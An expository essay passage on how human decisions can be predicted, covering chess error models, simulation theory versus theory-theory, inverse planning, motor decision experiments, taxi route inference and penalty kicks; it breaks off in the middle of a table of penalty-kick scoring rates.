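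The computer scientist Kenneth Regan has spent years on a more detailed model of this kind for chess. He describes the problem it solves, in *Human Decision Making (At Chess)*, as "converting utilities into probabilities". Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, took their utilities from a strong engine, Rybka 3, which scored up to 50 moves in each position. Their calculation has three steps:

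1. Find how much worse each move $i$ is than the best move. The model scales this difference down when one side is well ahead. If a player is three pawns up, losing one of them counts about 40 per cent as much as losing a pawn from a level position. Call the result $\delta_i$.
2. Compute $z_i = (\delta_i/s)^c$, where $s$ and $c$ describe the player's skill.
3. Set the probability of each move to $p_i = p_0^{\exp(z_i)}$, where $p_0$ is the probability of the best move, and choose $p_0$ so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

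The parameter $s$ is the player's sensitivity. A low $s$ means that she notices small differences between moves. The parameter $c$ is her consistency, and *stopped watches and data analytics* (2017) explains that it governs how often she makes large mistakes. Stronger players have a lower $s$ and a higher $c$. Regan and Haworth fitted both to tournament games from 2006 to 2009:

| Players' rating | s | c | Predicted share of moves matching the engine's favourite | Actual share |
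|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.080 | 0.513 | 56.2% | 56.3% |
| 2300 | 0.111 | 0.485 | 51.1% | 50.3% |
| 2000 | 0.143 | 0.464 | 46.9% | 46.1% |
| 1600 | 0.168 | 0.436 | 44.0% | 42.9% |

In this model, a player rated 2700 chooses moves A, B and C with probabilities of about 74, 25 and 0.2 per cent, close to softmax with β = 5. For a player rated 1600, the probabilities are about 65, 29 and 6 per cent, and no single value of β fits all three. A β of about 4 matches the odds between A and B but makes C only 1 per cent likely. The weaker player makes small mistakes about as often as the stronger one, but she loses a pawn far more often than softmax would predict from those small mistakes.

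The model predicts totals well, such as how many of a group's moves will match the engine's top-ranked move. The table shows that two numbers can summarise a rating group's play, but it doesn't test out-of-sample prediction, because Regan and Haworth fitted the model to the same games. The model is less useful for predicting a single move, because it always rates the engine's top-ranked move most likely.

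Investigators also use the model to test whether a player cheated by consulting an engine. They compare how many of the player's moves match the engine's with the number expected at her rating. To check the method, Regan and Haworth drew 10,000 random samples of nine games from players rated 2700. In 382 samples, the number of matches was at least two standard deviations above the prediction, whereas a normal distribution would give about 227 such samples. Real results vary more than the model allows for, so an investigator who took its probabilities literally would suspect too many honest players.

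### Mistakes that aren't random

In both softmax and Regan's model, a worse move is never more likely than a better one. But real players often prefer the worse move, for example when it wins a pawn immediately but loses the queen three moves later.

Regan found a sign of this in positions where the engine rated two moves exactly equal. A noise model gives both moves the same probability, but players chose the one the engine listed first 58 per cent of the time. Regan and Haworth think the first move looked better earlier in the engine's search and stayed first on the list when the other move's rating caught up. People who don't look as far ahead as the engine would see only the early advantage.

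One proposal is to score every move at several search depths, calculate the choice probabilities at each depth, and average them using weights that describe the player. Suppose a player can make a quiet move worth 0 or take a pawn, which looks worth +1 but is actually worth −8 because it loses her queen. Under softmax with β = 2, a player who sees the whole line has about a one in nine million chance of taking the pawn, while one who stops looking too early takes it 88 per cent of the time. If she stops too early three times in ten, the chance is 26 per cent. Adding a reasonable amount of noise to the true values would not predict a chance that high.

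Chess endgames show mistakes more clearly, because computers have solved every position with six or fewer pieces. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. The paper examined 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 from international tournaments.

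The danger of a chess position can be measured by its blunder potential, the share of legal moves that are blunders. Raising blunder potential by 0.2 increased the error rate more than lowering the player's rating by 600 points, a gap at which the stronger player almost always wins. World-class players rated 2700 blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did at 0.3.

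Anderson and colleagues then tried to predict which decisions in the amateur games were blunders, using a sample in which half were. Using blunder potential alone, they were right 73 per cent of the time, and adding other measures of difficulty raised this to 75 per cent. Accuracy was 55 per cent using only the players' ratings and 53 per cent using only the time left on the clock. Ratings mattered more among people facing the same position, where using them gave 62 per cent accuracy.

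A simple noise model fits the overall pattern fairly well. In this model, a player is $k$ times as likely to choose any given safe move as any given blunder, with $k$ about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. This is softmax with a utility of 1 for every safe move and 0 for every blunder, so $k = e^\beta$.

In the pawn ending from the last section, ten of the twelve legal moves throw away the win, and this model gives an amateur a 25 per cent chance of playing one of them (10 / (15 × 2 + 10)). But anyone who knows that a pawn can become a queen will almost never miss the win. The model may be right on average for positions with that blunder potential, but it is wrong about this one because it doesn't account for how easy the good move is to see.

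In a few common endgames, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. Raising $\beta$ always makes the best result more likely, so softmax could fit these positions only if stronger players chose more noisily than weaker ones. Perhaps experienced players share a rule of thumb that fails in these endgames, but Anderson and colleagues didn't test this.

In three-minute games, the blunder rate hardly changed with the time left until about the last ten seconds, when it rose steeply. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more, even in the same position. They were probably thinking for longer because they didn't know what to do.

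These players' errors look much more like failures to find good moves than signs that they wanted something other than a win. In the examples that Anderson and colleagues give of positions where stronger players did worse, the player had a forced win and couldn't lose, so giving up the win brought no later advantage. A player who wanted a draw could also choose one whether two moves led to it or twenty, yet errors rose steadily as bad moves became more common.

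Other aims are a more plausible explanation earlier in the game. Regan and Haworth expected players in trouble to take risks, and found that players who were behind gave away more, by the engine's count, than players who were equally far ahead. But a risky move may be the best chance against an opponent who makes mistakes, so this doesn't show that the players who were behind had stopped trying to win.

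### How far ahead people look

To predict particular mistakes, a forecaster needs a model of how people search. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) built one for a game like noughts and crosses, in which players try to get four in a row on a 4-by-9 board.

Their model quickly scores each position by counting features such as unfinished rows. It then looks ahead along the lines that seem most promising and drops moves with low scores. It also adds random noise to the scores and overlooks some features at random, as a distracted person might. A simulated player can therefore lose because she didn't look far enough ahead or didn't notice a row of three.

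The researchers fitted the model to each of 40 people and tested it on moves left out of the fitting. It predicted 40.8 per cent of these moves and did better than a predictor that always made a correct move, choosing at random when several were equally good. They also compared it with 22 alternative models and found that it needed the scoring, the search and the lapses of attention to predict people's choices.

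In another experiment, 30 people played over five sessions and improved by about 90 rating points. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses. The players didn't get better at scoring positions. In a softmax model, all of this would appear as an increase in $\beta$, although looking further ahead prevents different mistakes than paying closer attention does.

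When the time limit went up from 5 to 20 seconds a move, players planned further ahead but also overlooked more, and their results stayed about the same. A forecaster who assumed that extra time makes people more rational would have been wrong.

The model's fitted planning depths are about four to six moves, but these values are probably less reliable than the changes in them. Players usually report looking less far ahead than this, and the model often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) places the result in a long debate about whether experts mainly search further or mainly recognise patterns. Beginners may need a different model. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* compares an expert model based on this one with a simpler model that searches less.

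### Stronger, weaker and different predictors

A predictor who is stronger than the target can usually find the best option, but she also has to judge whether the target will find it. In Regan and Haworth's data, a chess engine's top move matched 56 per cent of moves by players rated 2700 and 43 per cent of moves by players rated 1600. The weaker the target, the more the predictor needs to know about its particular limits, and just playing worse herself won't help. An adult predicting a child's moves at noughts and crosses might expect the child to complete her own line but forget to block the adult's, rather than guess squares at random.

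A weaker predictor faces Vingean uncertainty and can't correct her forecasts this way, but she can use a program trained on the agent's past moves.

A predictor as strong as the agent can still predict it badly if the two make different mistakes. For example, chess engines can be weakened by limiting their search so that amateurs have a chance of winning, but an engine that wins as often as an amateur may still blunder in different positions. To find out whether one agent will predict another well, we should compare their choices in each position, especially their mistakes, and not just their results.

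People tend to overlook the same things, which helps them predict each other, but a model can still predict them better. Anderson and colleagues showed 720 visitors from chess forums pairs of endgames and asked in which one White had blundered. The visitors were right 69 per cent of the time, while a statistical model that relied mostly on the share of bad moves in each position was right 79 per cent.

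## Do people predict one another by imagining having the other's values?

A chess player who imagines herself in her opponent's seat will often make the same mistake he does, and so predict it. The philosopher Stephen Stich thought that people predict each other in roughly this way in everyday life. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich 2011), an essay from the early 1980s, he objected that Dennett's intentional stance treats its target as ideally rational, and people aren't.

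Dennett had offered three rough rules for taking the intentional stance. An agent has the beliefs it ought to have, given its senses, its needs and its history. It has the desires it ought to have, given its biological needs and the best ways of meeting them. It does whatever is rational given those beliefs and desires.

People break all three rules. An astronaut who calculates a control setting by hand can get the sum wrong and send his craft into a spin. He can also forget to allow for an asteroid that he can see through the window. People also have desires other than the ones they ought to have. Stich describes a man who collects spiders, though they have no resale value and he doesn't find them pretty. The man spends his holiday hunting for one in the Nevada desert, although he hates hot weather. A forecaster who gave him only the desires he ought to have would not predict that trip.

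Dennett claimed that when someone surprises us, we look for an unusual belief or aim before we question their rationality. Stich's counterexample is a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him two cents too little in change. Stich assumes that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or that he is a cheat.

Stich thinks we measure other people against ourselves, and he illustrates this with two factory employees. Oscar has to stop any operation that might cause an explosion, but one day he lets a dangerous one go ahead. His data logically implied an equation that any safety engineer would recognise as a warning, but nobody could have known this, because a mathematician proved the necessary theorem only six months later. Otto only has to order an evacuation when a red light flashes, but he sees the light, remembers the rule and does nothing.

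Both men failed to draw a conclusion that followed from their beliefs, so an ideal standard gives us no reason to treat them differently. We excuse Oscar because we would have missed the conclusion too, but we look for a hidden motive in Otto's case because we can't imagine making his mistake. A forecaster who imagines having Oscar's data will also correctly predict his failure, just as she predicts that someone won't find the prime factors of 82,717 in ten seconds.

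### Dennett's reply

Stich finds two answers in Dennett's writings. One is to keep the ideal and accept that the intentional stance can't predict lapses. Dennett wrote that the stance's assumptions put lapses "in principle beyond its scope". A chess player may predict that moving her queen will make her opponent forget about a knight, but Dennett thought that she was then relying on a loose generalisation about human weakness. If psychologists made that generalisation rigorous, predictions based on it would come from the design stance. He compared building a permitted amount of error into the theory of belief to adding a rule to chess that allows a limited number of illegal moves in each game.

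This answer works only if lapses are rare, and Dennett suggested that they are because natural selection favours creatures whose beliefs are mostly true. Stich replies that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which may be false. An animal that avoids everything similar to a meal that made it ill will have many false beliefs about food, but it is less likely to poison itself. Natural selection can also favour invalid reasoning shortcuts that usually give the right answer.

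In his other, more conciliatory answer, Dennett agreed by 1981 that people correct their forecasts using what they have learned about human beings, but he insisted that all this knowledge rests on a framework of rationality. *Making Sense of Ourselves* applies this to the lemonade stand. When someone points out the boy's mistake, we expect him to be surprised, apologise and hand over two cents. That is because we think he believed he had given the right change, and we assume he will respond sensibly when he learns that he hadn't.

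This is a good reply, but it leaves a smaller disagreement about where a forecaster should start. Dennett would start from the rational choice and correct it for known weaknesses, while Stich would start from what he would do himself. Stich's method works better for Oscar, because the forecaster will miss the equation too and doesn't need to know that it is hard to see. But the lemonade stand is an awkward example for Stich. An adult who imagines serving the lemonade will imagine giving the right change, so to predict the boy's mistake he needs to know that children are often bad at sums.

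### Letting your own mind make the decision

Several philosophers developed the idea of predicting from yourself into what they called simulation theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) dates its modern form to two articles of 1986, by Robert Gordon and Jane Heal, and names Alvin Goldman as an influential early defender from 1989. According to the theory, a predictor typically does the following:

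1. She works out which of the target's beliefs and desires matter to the choice.
2. She adopts them as pretend beliefs and desires, and keeps her own out of the way where they differ.
3. She feeds them into her own decision-making, which handles them much as it would handle real ones.
4. Her decision-making produces a decision. She doesn't act on it, but expects the target to do it.

A colleague predicting what the commuter from the first section will do would pretend to share the commuter's wishes and her beliefs about the two trains. The colleague finds herself inclined to stay to the end of the meeting, so she predicts that the commuter will take the 5.20. She doesn't get up and go to the station herself, because her decision-making is running "off-line", disconnected from action. She weighs the small risk against the small embarrassment in her own mind, so she doesn't need any opinion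 about how people in general weigh them.

Stich and Nichols (1995), in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, define the rival view, theory-theory, as the view that people predict behaviour using stored information, or misinformation, about how minds work. For example, the predictor might know that people usually accept a small risk of being late to avoid seeming rude, and infer that her colleague will stay. Her knowledge could consist of rules of thumb rather than anything like a scientific theory, and she might be no more aware of it than she is of the rules of grammar.

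We can't tell from a single forecast which method a predictor used, since both may lead her to predict the 5.20. The philosopher Susan Hurley proposed that predicting a decision counts as simulation if it reuses the mechanism that normally produces the predictor's own decisions. Someone who calculated her colleague's decision from a detailed knowledge of psychology might reach the same answer without simulating.

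Simulation is very plausible for some tasks. The psychologist Paul Harris imagines asking people to predict whether other English speakers will find a sentence grammatical. They would probably read the sentence, notice whether it sounded right to them and assume that others would agree. It would be odd if they had a second, matching grammar just for predicting other people's judgements.

Stich and Nichols accept this example, but point out that it concerns how we find out what someone believes. They are undecided about a related case, in which Sven believes that all Italians like pasta and learns that Maria is Italian. We may predict that Sven will say Maria likes pasta by reasoning from his premises ourselves, without coming to believe the conclusion, or we may use a tacit theory of how people reason. Stich and Nichols doubt that we also use our own decision-making to predict what someone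 will do from their beliefs and desires.

Goldman argued that simulation theory is simpler because people already have the decision-making ability it relies on. Stich and Nichols replied that simulation also requires a way to feed pretend beliefs into that ability and to stop us from acting on the results. Goldman answered that we need this anyway, for example to plan the route we would take if our friends chose a particular restaurant. But a driver could plan that route without pretending to want anything, the way an engineer works out how to build a bridge. So the argument from simplicity doesn't settle whether people predict one another by simulation.

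### The argument from error

Experiments might settle whether people predict one another by simulation or by theory. If a predictor uses the same decision machinery as her target, her forecasts should reproduce its quirks even when she has never heard of them. If she uses a theory of how people behave, she should go wrong wherever the theory is mistaken or incomplete. We can test this by finding something surprising that most people do and asking others to predict it. Stich and Nichols first used this argument from error against simulation theory in 1992.

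One of Stich and Nichols's examples comes from experiments by the psychologist Lee Ross and his colleagues. People took a short test and were told they were unusually good or bad at a task. About an hour later, the experimenters told them the results were bogus. Those first told they were good still said they would do well at the task, and those told they were bad still said they would do badly. When Stich and Nichols described the experiment to students who didn't know the outcome, the students' predictions were wrong more often than right.

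Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment is a more dramatic example. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks, which were fake, and 26 of the 40 volunteers continued to the highest level. Milgram had described the experiment to 14 psychology students, who expected on average that about one person in a hundred would do so. If the students were simulating, they apparently simulated people much less obedient than most of the students would probably have been themselves.

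Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, adds that the direction of such errors matters. She compares predicting people to predicting where an inner tube will land after it leaves a spiral waterslide. Someone who tests this with a scale model will make errors that scatter around the right answer. Many people who reason about it without a model draw a path that keeps curving after the slide ends, and almost nobody draws one that curves the other way. Their errors go mostly in one direction because many of them share a mistaken theory of motion.

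Saxe finds a similar pattern in an experiment with four-year-olds. A child and an adult sat in front of a dish of red and green beads and a dish of yellow ones. An experimenter moved a bead from the first dish into a bag, and only the child knew that it was green. Asked what colour the adult thought the bead was, the children overwhelmingly said red. A child who simulated the adult's ignorance should have said that the adult didn't know, and one who forgot to set aside her own knowledge should have said green. Saxe's explanation is that children of this age believe that people who don't know something get it wrong.

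Adults make systematic errors too, usually by overestimating how rational other people are, but sometimes by being too cynical about them. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives separately how often they were responsible for various good and bad events in their marriage. Spouses claimed about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones, but each predicted that the other would take more of the credit and less of the blame. Students who didn't know the couples predicted an even stronger bias.

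The couples' predictions are hard to explain by simulation alone. If a husband had based his prediction on how he himself answered, he would have correctly expected a fair answer from his wife. He seems instead to have applied a general belief that people flatter themselves.

### The dispute over lottery tickets

The argument from error works only if people have the quirk that predictors miss. This became a problem for a test based on an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer. In 1975 she reported that people who had picked their own lottery ticket wanted an average of $8.67 to sell it, while people who had been given one wanted $1.96. A ticket has the same chance of winning either way, so few people would expect such a large gap.

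Shaun Nichols, Stich and their colleagues ran a version of this experiment and asked other people to predict the result. The predictors did not foresee the difference, which the researchers counted as evidence against simulation. In *Choice or No Choice* (1995), Kühberger, Perner and colleagues then tried four times to reproduce the original difference under the same conditions and failed each time. They concluded that the effect depends on some unknown combination of factors, which makes it a poor test of whether people simulate.

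In their reply, *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, Nichols and his colleagues concede that the effect is much harder to produce than they had assumed. But they maintain that the ticket holders in their own study did show it, and that the predictors failed to predict it even though they had all the details of the situation.

That is a fair point about one study, but the test still has a problem. Suppose the effect appears in some groups and not in others, for reasons nobody understands. A predictor who simulates correctly and wouldn't show the effect herself will predict no difference, and she would have been right about the groups in the four later experiments. We can count her answer as an error of simulation only if we know that she would have shown the effect in the ticket holders' place. The obedience experiment is better evidence because the gap between forecast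 and behaviour is so large. Most of the volunteers obeyed to the end, so it is hard to believe that nearly all the students would have refused.

### Wrong inputs or wrong machinery?

Simulationists have a general reply to the argument from error. A simulation can go wrong because the predictor's decision machinery differs from the target's, or because she gave it the wrong pretend beliefs and desires. In the second case, a mistaken forecast doesn't show that she wasn't simulating.

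Harris used this reply to explain the students' mistakes about the bogus test results. The people in the experiment believed their results for an hour before they learned the truth, while the students heard the whole story at once and had no chance to become attached to the false result. Stich and Nichols thought this was a reasonable challenge, so they repeated the exercise with a handful of students, leaving a delay before the second part of the story. Most still gave the wrong answer, though the trial was too small and informal to prove much.

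They also cite an experiment by Günter Bierbrauer, who showed observers an exact re-enactment of one volunteer giving the maximum shock in Milgram's experiment. The observers still greatly underestimated how many others would obey, even when they had played the volunteer's part themselves. Having seen the re-enactment, they are less likely to have lacked information about the situation. But someone acting in a re-enactment isn't under the same pressure as someone who thinks the shocks are real, so the inputs may still have been wrong.

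Stich and Nichols object that a simulationist could always blame a wrong prediction on the pretend inputs, since these are never exactly like real ones. Unless she specifies in advance which differences matter, no experiment could count against her theory. She would also have to explain why everyday predictions are usually right if imperfect inputs can spoil them so easily.

People usually want more money to give up something they own than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000) found that owners overestimated how much buyers would pay, and buyers underestimated how much owners would ask. Each side's forecast was too close to its own valuation.

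Suppose an owner would sell a mug for $7 and a buyer would pay $3, and that each adjusts only halfway from their own price to the other's when imagining the other's position. Both will guess that the other's price is $5. An owner who asks for $5 thinks a buyer would just accept that price, and doesn't understand why nobody buys the mug.

Simulation explains more easily than theory-theory why owners' and buyers' errors go in opposite directions. The buyer knows that the owner has the mug, but she can't make herself feel reluctant to part with it, and the owner can't fully set that reluctance aside. A theory-theorist can say that neither side knows about the endowment effect, but owners and buyers presumably have the same general beliefs about people, so he still has to explain why their errors differ in direction.

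The simulationist can therefore say in advance which inputs should lead to wrong predictions. It is easy to pretend that a train leaves at 5.20 or that all Italians like pasta, but harder to pretend to be frightened, under pressure from an authority or attached to a possession. If people simulate, they should predict a choice well when it depends mainly on facts and badly when it depends on feelings they don't currently have. This would explain why most everyday predictions succeed and why predictions about Milgram's experiment failed.

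Wrong inputs don't explain every error. Saxe accepts that they can account for what psychologists call the curse of knowledge, the tendency to assume that others know what we know. But a simulationist who says that the four-year-olds used the wrong inputs still has to explain why they all chose red. The obvious explanation is that the inputs came from the children's beliefs about ignorance, which would mean that they relied partly on a theory. *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* maintains that simulation can explain systematic errors, both those that children make and those that are too generous or too cynical about adults. Heal instead restricts simulation to rational thinking. Experiments on biases then don't count against her theory, but simulation alone can't predict those biases.

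Most of the evidence fits a mixture of the two methods. In the hybrid that Saxe describes, people use their beliefs about minds to set up a simulation and correct its result. An adult at the lemonade stand can do the sum himself, then allow for the boy's age. Nichols and Stich later moved towards a mixed view too. They noticed that people predict some things well, such as what others will infer from evidence, and other things badly, such as biased decisions. They proposed a presumption that simulation produces the accurate predictions and something else produces the inaccurate ones. Saxe rejects this because a simplified theory can also be right most of the time. Her objection seems correct, since the mistaken theory of motion works well enough for everyday events such as apples falling and bicycles swerving.

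### Working backwards from actions to goals

The colleague in the first section had told us what she wanted, or we knew her well enough to guess. With strangers, we often have to infer it from what they do. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, proposed a mathematical model of how people do this. In the model, an observer assumes that others plan approximately rationally, and asks which goal would best explain the actions she has seen:

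$$P(g \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(a \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

Here $g$ is a possible goal, $a$ is the observed action, and $P(g)$ is how likely the observer thought the goal was before seeing the action. $P(a \mid g)$ is the probability that someone with that goal would take that action, and it comes from a model of noisy choice such as softmax.

For example, suppose a woman walking through a grid of streets is equally likely to be going to the library or the station. The library is due east of her, so turning north would add two blocks to her walk. The station is to the north-east, so both turns are equally good. If each extra block lowers her utility by 1 and $\beta$ is 1, someone going to the library would turn east with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88 per cent. Someone going to the station would do so half the time. If she turns east, the observer should think it 64 per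 cent likely that she is going to the library (0.88 / (0.88 + 0.5)). If she faces the same choice at the next corner and turns east again, the probability rises to 76 per cent.

The inference depends on how rational the observer thinks the woman is. If $\beta$ were 0, she would be wandering at random, and her turns would give no evidence of where she was going. With a very high $\beta$, the first turn alone would raise the probability that she was going to the library to 67 per cent.

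Baker and his co-authors tested the model in three experiments with animated figures moving through simple mazes. In the first, people watched a figure's path and rated how likely it was to be heading for each of several goals. Their ratings closely matched the model's probabilities, with a correlation above 0.9 for the best version. The fit depended partly on what each version assumed about goals, such as whether a figure could switch goals on the way.

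Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2016) extended this idea in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*. They argue that people, including young children, expect others to choose whatever gives them the greatest reward after subtracting the effort and other drawbacks of getting it. An observer can therefore learn more from some choices than from others. Suppose a colleague can get coffee downstairs or walk ten minutes to another café, and the walk lowers her utility by 3 units. If she walks, she must prefer the distant café's coffee by more than 3 units. If she goes downstairs, she might still prefer the distant café's coffee by 2 units, which is too little to make up for the walk.

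These models are closely related to the algorithms engineers use to infer reward functions from behaviour, but here they describe what an observer thinks. They are compatible with both sides of the simulation debate. To work out how likely someone going to the library is to turn east, an observer could imagine wanting to go there herself or rely on a general belief that people take short routes.

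### Using the model and being right

The maze experiments are good evidence that people interpret simple movements by assuming that others pursue their goals efficiently. They don't test whether real people do so, because the experimenters designed the figures' paths and the figures had no goals. A correlation above 0.9 means that the observers' answers closely matched the model's. To find out whether observers infer goals correctly, we would have to ask them about real people and compare their answers with those people's actual goals.

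Milgram's experiment makes that kind of comparison, with choices in place of goals. The students' forecasts would have looked reasonable to almost anyone who assumed that people act on their values, since few people want to hurt a stranger. A researcher might have modelled those forecasts very accurately, but the same model would have been wrong about what most of the volunteers did.

The assumption probably works well for someone walking to a library, because she knows which routes are short and has no strong reason to take a long one. Even an observer with a crude theory of minds will predict her correctly, and can then become confident in the theory without having tested it on a harder case. If the observer asks friends whether a prediction sounds plausible, their agreement is little extra evidence, because they probably used the same method and may have made the same errors.

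## In which narrow human tasks does the method predict well?

An observer can easily predict the route of someone walking to a library, but being right teaches her little about people. Researchers have run stricter tests in a few other tasks. They worked out what a person with a particular goal should do, then measured how closely real people's behavior matched.

### Pointing next to a penalty

In 2003, Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy asked people to touch a screen very quickly. Touching a green circle earned points, and touching a red circle that partly covered it lost points. A touch in the overlap counted as both. People had too little time to hit the exact spot they aimed at, so every touch was a gamble whose odds depended on where they aimed and how widely their touches scattered.

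The researchers measured each person's scatter and used it to calculate the expected gain of every aim point $a$. If green earns 100 points and red loses 100, this is:

$$G(a) = 100\,P(\text{green} \mid a) - 100\,P(\text{red} \mid a)$$

*Dissecting Bayes* gives typical measurements from the experiment. The circles had a radius of 8.97 mm, their centres were one and a half radii apart, and touches scattered around the aim point with a standard deviation of 3.89 mm. We can work out the best aim point from these figures:

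| Aim point | Chance of touching green | Chance of touching red | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the green circle | 93% | 9% | 84 |
| 1.7 mm further from the red circle | 91% | 4% | 87 |

Beyond 1.7 mm, she would lose more points by missing the green circle than she saved by avoiding the red one. If touching the red circle lost her 500 points, the best aim point would be 3.4 mm from the centre, where she would earn about 78 points a touch, compared with 47 for aiming at the centre.

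The same reasoning applies to a footballer taking a penalty. *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk* explains that a player with an accurate shot can aim close to the post, while a less accurate player should aim nearer the middle of the goal.

Wolpert and Landy (2012), in *Motor control is decision-making*, report that people's aim points maximised expected gain, within measurement error. *Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood* found much the same in a similar task. When the best aim point moved by 1 mm, adults moved theirs by 0.97 mm on average. But the best aim point explained only about half of the variation in where adults aimed, so the method predicted the average much better than it predicted each person in each condition.

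These results are less impressive than they look, because a person can aim badly in this task and lose little. In the example with a 100-point penalty, someone who moved her aim only half as far as she should would average about 86 points, or 99 per cent of the maximum. *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* points out that such experiments aren't sensitive tests of whether people know their own scatter. *Dissecting Bayes* adds that someone who overestimated small probabilities would have almost the same best aim point as someone who judged them correctly.

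One experiment that Wolpert and Landy review was a harder test of this knowledge. Just after people began to reach, the circles disappeared behind a large pattern, which sometimes drifted left or right. The drift pulled their hands sideways by reflex, so their touches scattered more horizontally than vertically. People aimed as though the scatter were equal in all directions, and scored less than they could have. A forecaster would have predicted their aim better by assuming they held that false belief than by assuming they knew the true odds.

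People are also good at deciding how fast to move. In *Trading off speed and accuracy in rapid, goal-directed movements* (Dean, Wu and Maloney, 2007), a target's value fell steadily to zero, so people had to choose between a fast, inaccurate reach and a slower, more accurate one for fewer points. The performance of 13 of the 16 people was indistinguishable from the best possible for someone with their accuracy.

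### The same gambles with money and with movement

People often depart from expected utility theory when they choose between lotteries on paper. They might do better in motor tasks because they are better at gambles that depend on their own movements, or because the two kinds of experiment differ in some other way. Wu, Delgado and Maloney tested this in *Economic decision-making compared with an equivalent motor task* (2009) by giving the same people the same gambles in both forms.

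In the money form, a person might choose between a 24 per cent chance of \$30 and a 20 per cent chance of \$36. For the motor form, the researchers first had people practise hitting a target, which showed how widely each person's touches scattered. They could then offer each person the same choice with two targets, one she would hit 24 per cent of the time for \$30 and another she would hit 20 per cent of the time for \$36.

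Wu and colleagues' supplement describes multiplying both probabilities in these gambles by two, three and four, up to a choice between a 96 per cent chance of \$30 and an 80 per cent chance of \$36. The two options have equal average payouts at every step. Someone who maximises expected utility may prefer either option, but she must prefer the same one each time, because multiplying both probabilities by the same number can't change which option has the higher expected utility.

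People valued the money in much the same way in both tasks, but treated the probabilities differently. In the money task they gave small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, which is the usual pattern. In the motor task they did the opposite. The size of the effect is clearer from a follow-up brain-imaging study, Wu, Delgado and Maloney (2011), in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Utility of Monetary Outcome and Probability Weight*. With the median weights from that study, we get:

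| True probability | Weight in the money task | Weight in the motor task |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 15% |
| 80% | 75% | 87% |

Suppose someone has these weights and values every dollar equally. In the money task, she will prefer a 96 per cent chance of \$30 to an 80 per cent chance of \$36, but a 20 per cent chance of \$36 to a 24 per cent chance of \$30. In the target task, she will have the opposite preferences. A forecaster who knew how much she valued \$30 and \$36 would still need to know which task she was doing to predict her choices.

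*Movement planning under risk differs from decision making under risk* (Dal Martello, 2006) reported an earlier and much smaller experiment, in which five of eight people chose between motor gambles in a way consistent with maximising expected gain, but none of them did so when the odds were explicit. The 2009 result is more informative because it measures the direction of the errors. It is also consistent with the near-perfect pointing found in 2003, because misjudging probabilities hardly moves the best aim point but can easily change which of two closely matched gambles looks better.

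### Taxi drivers' routes

In the pointing task, the experimenters decided what people should want by assigning the points. A forecaster predicting a driver's route, however, has to work out what the driver wants from how he drives. The driver wants to reach his destination, but he may also prefer motorways or dislike left turns.

In 2008, Brian Ziebart and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University inferred such preferences from the satellite-tracking records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They gave each stretch of road a cost based on features such as its speed, its type and the turns it required. They then adjusted the weight on each feature until the model's routes had, on average, the same features as the drivers' routes. The probability of a route depended on its total cost:

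$$P(\text{route}) \propto e^{-\text{cost}(\text{route})}$$

This is softmax applied to whole routes. If only two routes were possible and their costs differed by 1 unit, the driver would take the lower-cost one 73 per cent of the time.

The researchers fitted the weights to a fifth of the trips and predicted the route of each remaining trip from its start and end points. The obvious alternative was to predict that drivers take the fastest route.

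| Prediction | Average share of the route matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72% | 43% |
| Learned costs | 79% | 53% |

The learned costs did better on new trips, but most of the success came from knowing the destination and assuming the driver wouldn't waste time. Unlike a method that counts past routes, the model could also predict a trip between two places when no driver in the records had made that trip.

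In 2024, Matt Barnes and his colleagues at Google described a version of the approach that covers the world's road network. It improved the accuracy of suggested routes, judged against the routes people actually took, by 16 to 24 per cent.

A good forecast of this kind doesn't show that drivers choose the best route, since the model inferred their preferences from the routes they chose. If they avoid a fast road out of habit, the model may treat the habit as a dislike of that type of road. In one laboratory task, by contrast, experimenters set the cost of crossing each part of a surface and asked people to move a finger to a goal. According to Wolpert and Landy, their routes earned on average 30 per cent less than the best ones.

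Records of everyday travel also show people departing from the best route. Shanjiang Zhu and David Levinson found in 2015 that most drivers they tracked in Minneapolis–St Paul didn't take the shortest path. In 2021, Christian Bongiorno and his colleagues analysed the walks of more than 14,000 pedestrians in two American cities and found that people tend to take a different route back. If each street is equally desirable to walk in both directions, a model in which people choose the best route can't explain this. Bongiorno's team could explain it better by assuming that people prefer streets that point towards their destination.

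### Penalty kicks and tennis serves

When two people want opposite things, each has a reason to be unpredictable. If a footballer always shot penalties to his better side, goalkeepers would soon learn to dive that way. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in such contests each side has a minimax strategy, which gives it the best result it can guarantee against any opponent. Often this means choosing at random with particular probabilities.

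Ignacio Palacios-Huerta tested this prediction in 2003 on 1,417 penalty kicks from professional football. He classed each kick by whether it went to the kicker's natural side, where he shoots better, and by which way the goalkeeper dived. These were the shares of kicks that scored:

| | Goalkeeper dives to the kicker's weak side | Goalkeeper dives to the kicker's natural side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to the weak side | 58.3% | 95.0% |
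| Kick to the natural side | 92.9% | 69.9% |

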